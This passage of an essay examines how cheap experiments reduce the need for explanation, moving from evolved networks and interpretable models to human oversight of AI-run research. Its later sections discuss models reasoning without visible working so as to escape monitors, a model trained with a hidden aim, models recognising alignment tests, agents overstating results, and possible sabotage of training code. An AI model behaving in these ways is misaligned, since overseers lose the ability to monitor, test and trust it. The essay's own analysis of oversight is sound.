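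An expensive final trial therefore leads people to look for explanations only when no cheaper method can predict its result. Better simulators of cells and patients would weaken the pressure to find explanations in drug discovery, as better simulators of radios already have in radio design.

### Networks that paid for their connections

The best experimental evidence concerns complexity. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2012) used simulated evolution to test whether penalizing connections would make networks divide into separate parts, or modules.

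Each network received a pattern of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to detect whether both sides contained one. An engineer would naturally build one detector for each side and combine their answers. Each run started with 1,000 random networks and bred from the better ones for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs for each of two methods. One method selected networks only for correct answers across all 256 possible patterns. The other also favoured networks with a low sum of squared connection lengths, though this sum affected selection only a quarter of the time.

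Each network's modularity score comes from splitting the network into groups of nodes and comparing the number of connections inside the groups with the number a random network would have. A higher score means the groups are more separate.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that separated left from right | 0% | 56% |
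| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from a further test. The researchers took networks that already answered perfectly, changed the question, and counted how many generations the networks took to answer perfectly again.

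The penalty did not reduce performance, and it even helped the search. Clune and colleagues found perfect networks of many kinds, both tangled and modular, so rewarding only correct answers did not favour the modular ones. They also ruled out some simpler explanations. Adding a random second goal didn't have the same effect, and neither did making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length did produce modules. Another group later got modules in the same way when optimising the layout of computer chips.

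Earlier simulations produced modules without a connection penalty, by repeatedly changing the overall goal while keeping the same subproblems. At its most effective, this method worked about as well as the penalty. But it needs goals that change at the right speed, whereas an engineer can add a connection penalty to any score.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that penalizing connections also leads networks to form modules made of smaller modules. Without the penalty, this didn't happen even when the task itself had that structure. Thompson thought engineers relied on this kind of nested division to reason about circuits.

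Neither experiment tested whether people understood the networks better. Clune and colleagues say modular networks are easier to understand, which is plausible because a person could study the left detector without the right one. But the networks had at most 14 nodes between input and output, the task had an obvious division into left and right, and 44% of the runs with a connection cost still failed to separate the two.

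The choice of penalty also matters. PrefixRL rewarded small adders, but a small adder can still be tangled, and engineers can't easily predict how moving one joining point will change an adder's size. A penalty on long connections targets tangles more directly.

### Is there usually a simple design to find?

Penalizing complexity does little good if every simple design performs badly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that good simple models often exist. She studies machine learning for decisions such as bail and credit, where the design is a formula that predicts what a person will do.

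The argument in Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starts from the set of models that do nearly as well as the best one. In symbols, a model f belongs to the set if

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

where L is the error on the data and θ is the loss of accuracy that people would accept. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 21% is in the set. Statisticians call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes complicated models that a simple one can imitate closely, and then the simple one belongs to the set too.

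Rudin's examples include a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison provides little evidence about automated search. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is a better example. The organisers asked for black boxes, meaning models too complicated for people to follow, with explanations added afterwards, but an interpretable model did just as well.

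The program that found the three rules minimised

(share of wrong predictions) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if that rule removes at least one percentage point of error. This penalizes complexity, much as the connection cost does.

The argument requires that simple models can imitate complicated ones and that people describe the data with meaningful quantities, such as age, instead of raw pixels. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the outcome should be noisy. For example, nobody can predict exactly who will be rearrested, so many models do about equally well. In vision and language, the right answer is usually fixed, as when a photograph shows a chair, and very complicated networks do best.

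This limits how far the argument applies to engineering, because a given metal shape always has the same effect on a radio signal. But noise is only one reason a task can have many good designs. Clune's task had no noise, and many networks still solved it perfectly, including modular ones.

Engineers can get a rough idea beforehand of whether a simple model is worth looking for. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, suggest running several standard methods on the same data. If they all score about the same, the set of good models is probably large, so a simple one may be worth looking for. Random designs in the usual architecture-search spaces also scored about the same, and RegNet's simple rule worked well in that field.

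### Objections to Rudin's argument

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) explains why studies might disagree about whether simplicity reduces accuracy. A model's error has two parts: the error of the best model in its class, and the extra error from choosing the wrong model because the data are limited. Restricting the choice to simple models can't reduce the first part, but it may reduce the second. For example, a complicated class with errors of 10% and 4% has a total error of 14%. A simple class with errors of 12% and 1% would be more accurate, with a total of 13%, but one with errors of 16% and 1% would be less accurate, with a total of 17%.

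More data usually reduces the second part, so cheap trials could remove some of the advantage of simple models by supplying plenty of data.

The measured difference in accuracy between opaque and interpretable models is often small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-related tasks in which opaque models were somewhat more accurate, and another in public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Predictors built only from explanations of the black box scored up to 0.895. The paper concludes that its results are some evidence against Rudin's position, because people could keep the more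 accurate model and still learn nearly as much from its explanations, but that they don't settle the matter.

That addresses how much the explanations convey, but Rudin's main complaint is that they can be false. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that when many models do equally well, even a perfect explanation describes only the one that training happened to produce, and another run might produce an equally good model that works differently. The paper restricts which models training can produce, and does so for language, where Rudin's argument from noise is weakest.

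Simple models can also take more computing to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. In 1984 nobody could search thoroughly for the best small decision tree, but a program can now find a good one in seconds or minutes. The fall in the price of computing therefore helps engineers search for designs that are simple as well as for any design that works.

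### Improvements that slow the next ones

A company that accepts every improvement may later be slowed by the added complexity. Kellogg Insight's *The Hidden Cost of Successful Experiments* (2025) describes a mathematical model of this by Yudi Huang, Sébastien Martin and Zhiwei Qin. Martin had helped the taxi company Lyft test a learning algorithm that matched drivers with riders. Nearly every measurement improved, and Lyft adopted it worldwide in 2021. But the algorithm was opaque, which in effect made the what-if test harder to apply to other teams' designs. Those teams had to guess how the algorithm would react to anything they wanted to try, and tests of such system-wide changes took longer.

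In the model, each successful experiment makes the company better off and either raises its complexity or leaves it unchanged. Higher complexity means only a lower chance of a successful experiment on any given day. The researchers found no limit to the damage if a company accepts every success. A company with low complexity can gain by turning down some improvements. Past a certain threshold, improvements are so rare that the company does better to accept every one. Huang says the only solution then is often to rebuild from scratch.

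The price of an experiment affects whether rebuilding a design is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that one experiment in ten succeeds at first, and each success cuts the chance of the next by 5%. The first 20 improvements take about 340 experiments and the next 20 take about 950. A rebuild after the first 20 that kept the gains but removed the complexity would save about 610 experiments. That is worth $4.6 million at $7,500 an experiment, but only $6,100 at $10. A company with very cheap experiments may therefore never find it worthwhile to rebuild, even as its product gets harder to improve.

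Martin warns against reading too much into one model, and nobody has measured this kind of complexity in a real company. The modularity experiment did find something similar, since the tangled networks took about 20 times as many generations to adapt. However, *Stabilization Without Simplification* (2026), a theoretical model of how software changes, suggests that developers and their tools adapt to a complicated system until working on it becomes routine. That would keep an old product usable, though people can follow a routine without knowing the reasons for it, as the manioc growers did.

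Martin also suggests a cheaper remedy than rebuilding. A company can switch off an old improvement for a while and remove it for good if nothing gets worse. This is an ablation on a working product, and it gets cheaper as trials do.

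## What this predicts for human oversight of AI-run research

Companies that train AI models run many small experiments and very few large ones. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training recipes in runs of up to 10^19 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, near the top of what AI companies have used, takes ten million times as much computing. Chip engineers work in a similar way, simulating a circuit thousands of times before paying for one set of masks.

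In the earlier cases, an expensive final trial led people to look for explanations only when they had no cheaper way to predict its result, and AI companies do have a cheaper way.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Researchers call its prediction error the loss. Loss falls quite regularly as training runs get larger, so a team can train a few small models and extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

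Suppose a tenfold increase in computing removes 20% of the avoidable loss under method A and 22% under method B, which starts slightly worse.

| Avoidable loss | 10^20 operations | 10^21 operations | 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.328 |
| Method B | 1.020 | 0.796 | 0.294 |

A team that tests only the smallest size will choose A, and its full-size model will be about 11% worse than it could have been. A team that tests two sizes can see that B improves faster without needing to know why, though a difference of 0.004 could easily be luck.

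Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many real improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin followed had a similar problem, since three techniques that hurt its small network helped a larger one. Small runs are useful but imperfect tests of what will work at larger scale, and running more of them at the same size doesn't fix that.

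Loss also leaves out much of what determines a model's capabilities. Lorica (2026) reports, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Companies can predict roughly how good a model will be overall, but they are much less able to predict its particular abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

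### Who is speeding up the research

Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for improving models, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. If models improved only because companies bought more chips, their designs would hardly change and AI-run research would matter less. "Algorithms" here includes better data as well as changes to the model and training method. In Patel and Han's small runs, better data from 2019 to 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, while changes to the model and training method made it 3.7 times as efficient. People can read the rules that selected the data, but not what a model learned from that data.

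OpenAI's loss figures suggest that progress has sped up. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

The bend in the curve doesn't show that AI did the research. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce the same bend. The sample of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend comes from the measurement.

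METR's study of Anthropic is more direct. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

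Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it is too high. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a sensible company also buys K times as much computing to test their extra ideas. Progress then rises K-fold, but labour accounts for only 55% of the rise (on a logarithmic scale). AI's share is therefore 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. That figure depends on how easily Anthropic could get more computing, but it seems right to give computing some of the credit, because ideas contribute little until somebody tests them.

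It also changes what the toy calculation at the start predicts. Agents have made experiments easier to think up and code, but the computing to run them still costs money. When the effort of study falls faster than the cost of trials, a sensible team studies more. But the AI can do the studying, so a company may reason more before each experiment while its employees reason less. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article that relays METR's interviews at third hand, quotes one researcher saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see what works. This is an anecdote, and nobody has measured how much thought goes into those ideas.

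### More code than people can read

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that the daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate is much less certain than a count of code because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates its computing.

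An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read all the code produced at the new rate. Nobody has to read failed experiments, and Karpathy's agent kept only 20 of its 700 changes. But agents may soon keep more changes than people can read.

Review also takes up a larger share of a project's time as everything else speeds up. Suppose that human review takes 10% of the time on a project and AI makes the other 90% fifty times faster. The whole project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of the original time. Halving the review time would cut this to 0.068, making the project 74% faster. Before AI, halving it would have made the project only about 5% faster. AI therefore gives a company in a race a much stronger reason to cut review, while also producing more work to review.

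Human review still finds problems that automatic tests miss. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes to their projects that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The tests were a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgement, at least with the agents of that time.

Whether reviewers understand what they approve is a separate question. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested something close to it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished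 the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could have been chance.

Unlike almost all of the earlier cases, this study used random assignment, and it supports the third link in the claim, that people who reason less beforehand understand the result less. Among programmers who used the assistant, those who handed over the work generally scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or questioned the code after the AI had written it, scored 65% or more. The participants chose their own way of working, so stronger programmers may simply have asked more questions. The study also covered only one short session with an unfamiliar library, and a senior engineer who reviews familiar code may do much better.

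People may not notice the gap themselves. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to test reviewers' understanding with what-if questions instead of asking them whether they understood.

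AI reviewers can take over part of the job, as they did in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. But agents sometimes overstate their results, so someone still has to decide whether an agent has answered an objection.

### Reasoning that stays out of sight

People can also oversee an agent by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. A research agent's notes may show why it chose an experiment, which the finished code doesn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called such reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it may be fragile.

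The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence of the fragility. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Both times are estimates of difficulty. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening faster than they expected.

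In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that holds, the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss makes oversight harder, whoever or whatever caused it, because better pretraining lets a model do more of a problem without writing anything down.

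Forty minutes is still much shorter than a research project. An agent that plans a week of experiments probably has to write down much of its plan to keep track of it. It is most likely to leave out short steps of reasoning, such as why it rated one experiment more promising than another.

### Proofs that people understood afterwards

People can still understand the results of AI-run research. In November 2026, a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The proof checker Lean certified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also worked through the proof and understood it.

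The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which involves finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, which they then verified, simplified and clarified. People could evidently simplify the AI's solution, unlike the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis.

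Both results had an exact statement to work towards. For the spanning tree, the algorithm has to return a set of links T such that

- T connects every point,
- cost(T) ≤ cost(T′) for every other set T′ that connects every point, and
- the number of steps is at most a fixed multiple of the number of links in the network.

Mathematicians have defined every term, and the statement covers all networks, including those nobody will ever try.

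A comparable statement for a safe AI system might be that no input leads it to cause serious harm. "No input" covers anything anyone might write to it. To prove what an answer causes, a checker would need to model who reads it and what they do next, since the same paragraph about poisons could help a nurse or a murderer. People also disagree about which harms are serious and which are worth risking for some benefit.

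Engineers can still prove narrower properties, for example that the software around an agent never lets it open a connection outside the company's network. That proof concerns ordinary code, so it holds even if nobody understands the model. But it doesn't cover harm the agent could do inside the network, such as putting a subtle fault into the next model's training code.

### Using AI to explain AI

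The code that trains a model is usually readable, but the trained model isn't. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence from pretraining, a "much simpler and less interpretable process". A company could therefore understand every change its agents make to the training code and still know little about the resulting model.

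Researchers have tried to automate the explaining. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 read passages of text marked with how strongly a neuron responded to each word, and wrote a short explanation, such as "responds to words about legal disputes".
2. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict how the neuron would respond to other text.
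3. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real responses.

Most explanations did badly on this what-if test. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. This is partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so later researchers have tried to explain patterns across many neurons instead.

In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave an AI agent the harder task of finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The agent could question the model and look at patterns inside it. It found the aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. So running many trials helped here, as it did with ablations. But the investigators knew there was something to find, and a company checking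 a new model wouldn't know that.

Current models would probably do better at both tasks, though the models that need explaining have grown too. AISI doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Positions on opacity and control

In July 2025, Helen Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Their account, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), predicts that human oversight will decline as AI does more of the research. People would have fewer results they can read, less time to read them, and strong competitive pressure to go fast. Some participants expected AI to take over the whole process, while others expected people to stay central because progress would keep requiring new kinds of work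 that AI couldn't yet do. The workshop also concluded that new data might not settle this disagreement, since each side can explain away the other's evidence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI is becoming powerful faster than researchers are learning to see inside it, and that people should not deploy such systems without understanding how they work. He hoped that by 2027 researchers would be able to examine a model much as a doctor uses a brain scan, and find most of its problems. Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation of the evolved circuit offers some support for this hope, since it gave reason to think a sudden failure was unlikely.

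Amodei has since called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced models, which would give interpretability time to catch up. Pachocki has proposed a way to do this, in which companies would agree on limits on loss and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Kaplan supports shared measures but objects that a limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning and push companies to rely on it more.

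*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people can control a system without understanding how its parts work if they know each part's function. They can decide each part's task, information and resources, and test what it produces. Chip engineers already work this way when they rely on an equivalence checker. The argument is strong for a part with a narrow job, but weaker for an agent with broad instructions to improve the company's next model, because nobody can list in advance everything that such a job might involve.

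Other critics would rather test a system's behaviour than examine its inner workings. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often has good evidence that a treatment works without knowing why. Theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors. He would therefore ask for careful evidence that an AI system is accurate in the setting where people will use it, and would not insist on an explanation. The drug cases largely support his view.

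But an AI model, unlike a drug, may respond differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In November 2026, METR's Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor described an experiment in which AI investigators examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. This makes a good result on an alignment test harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the models behaved better in those tests. London's approach depends on tests that resemble real use, which are getting harder to build.

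These positions conflict less than they seem to. Drexler's suits the parts of AI research that people can specify, such as writing a faster program for a known calculation. London's suits systems with one job and plenty of evidence from real use. Amodei's argument is strongest for a general agent that helps build its successor, because there is no full specification and the important failures may be too rare or too harmful to wait for.

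### Four forecasts

If code keeps growing faster than the number of people who can review it, people will read a shrinking share of the changes that go into new AI models. The fraction of accepted changes that a person has read would show whether this is happening. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies track how often people review or step in. People could read most changes and still understand less, so companies should also ask a sample of reviewers what-if questions.

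If pretraining keeps improving as fast as it did in 2026, models will solve much harder problems without visible reasoning, and AISI's figure of 40 minutes should pass two hours in its tests of models released in 2027. If the figure stops rising while loss keeps falling, the link that Wang and colleagues found is weaker than it looks.

As long as small runs predict large ones well, companies will have little commercial reason to explain their models, and will use only a small share of their computing to do so. Figures like those Anthropic has begun to publish on how it divides its computing could show this. If an expensive training run failed for no visible reason, companies would probably raise that share quickly, much as Bosch studied the steel in BASF's reactors after they burst.

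Where AI research produces things with exact specifications, people will use many designs they don't understand, with few bad results. When these products fail, investigators should find mistakes in the specifications more often than in the machine-checked parts. If they regularly find faults in the checked parts, the checks are less reliable than engineers think.
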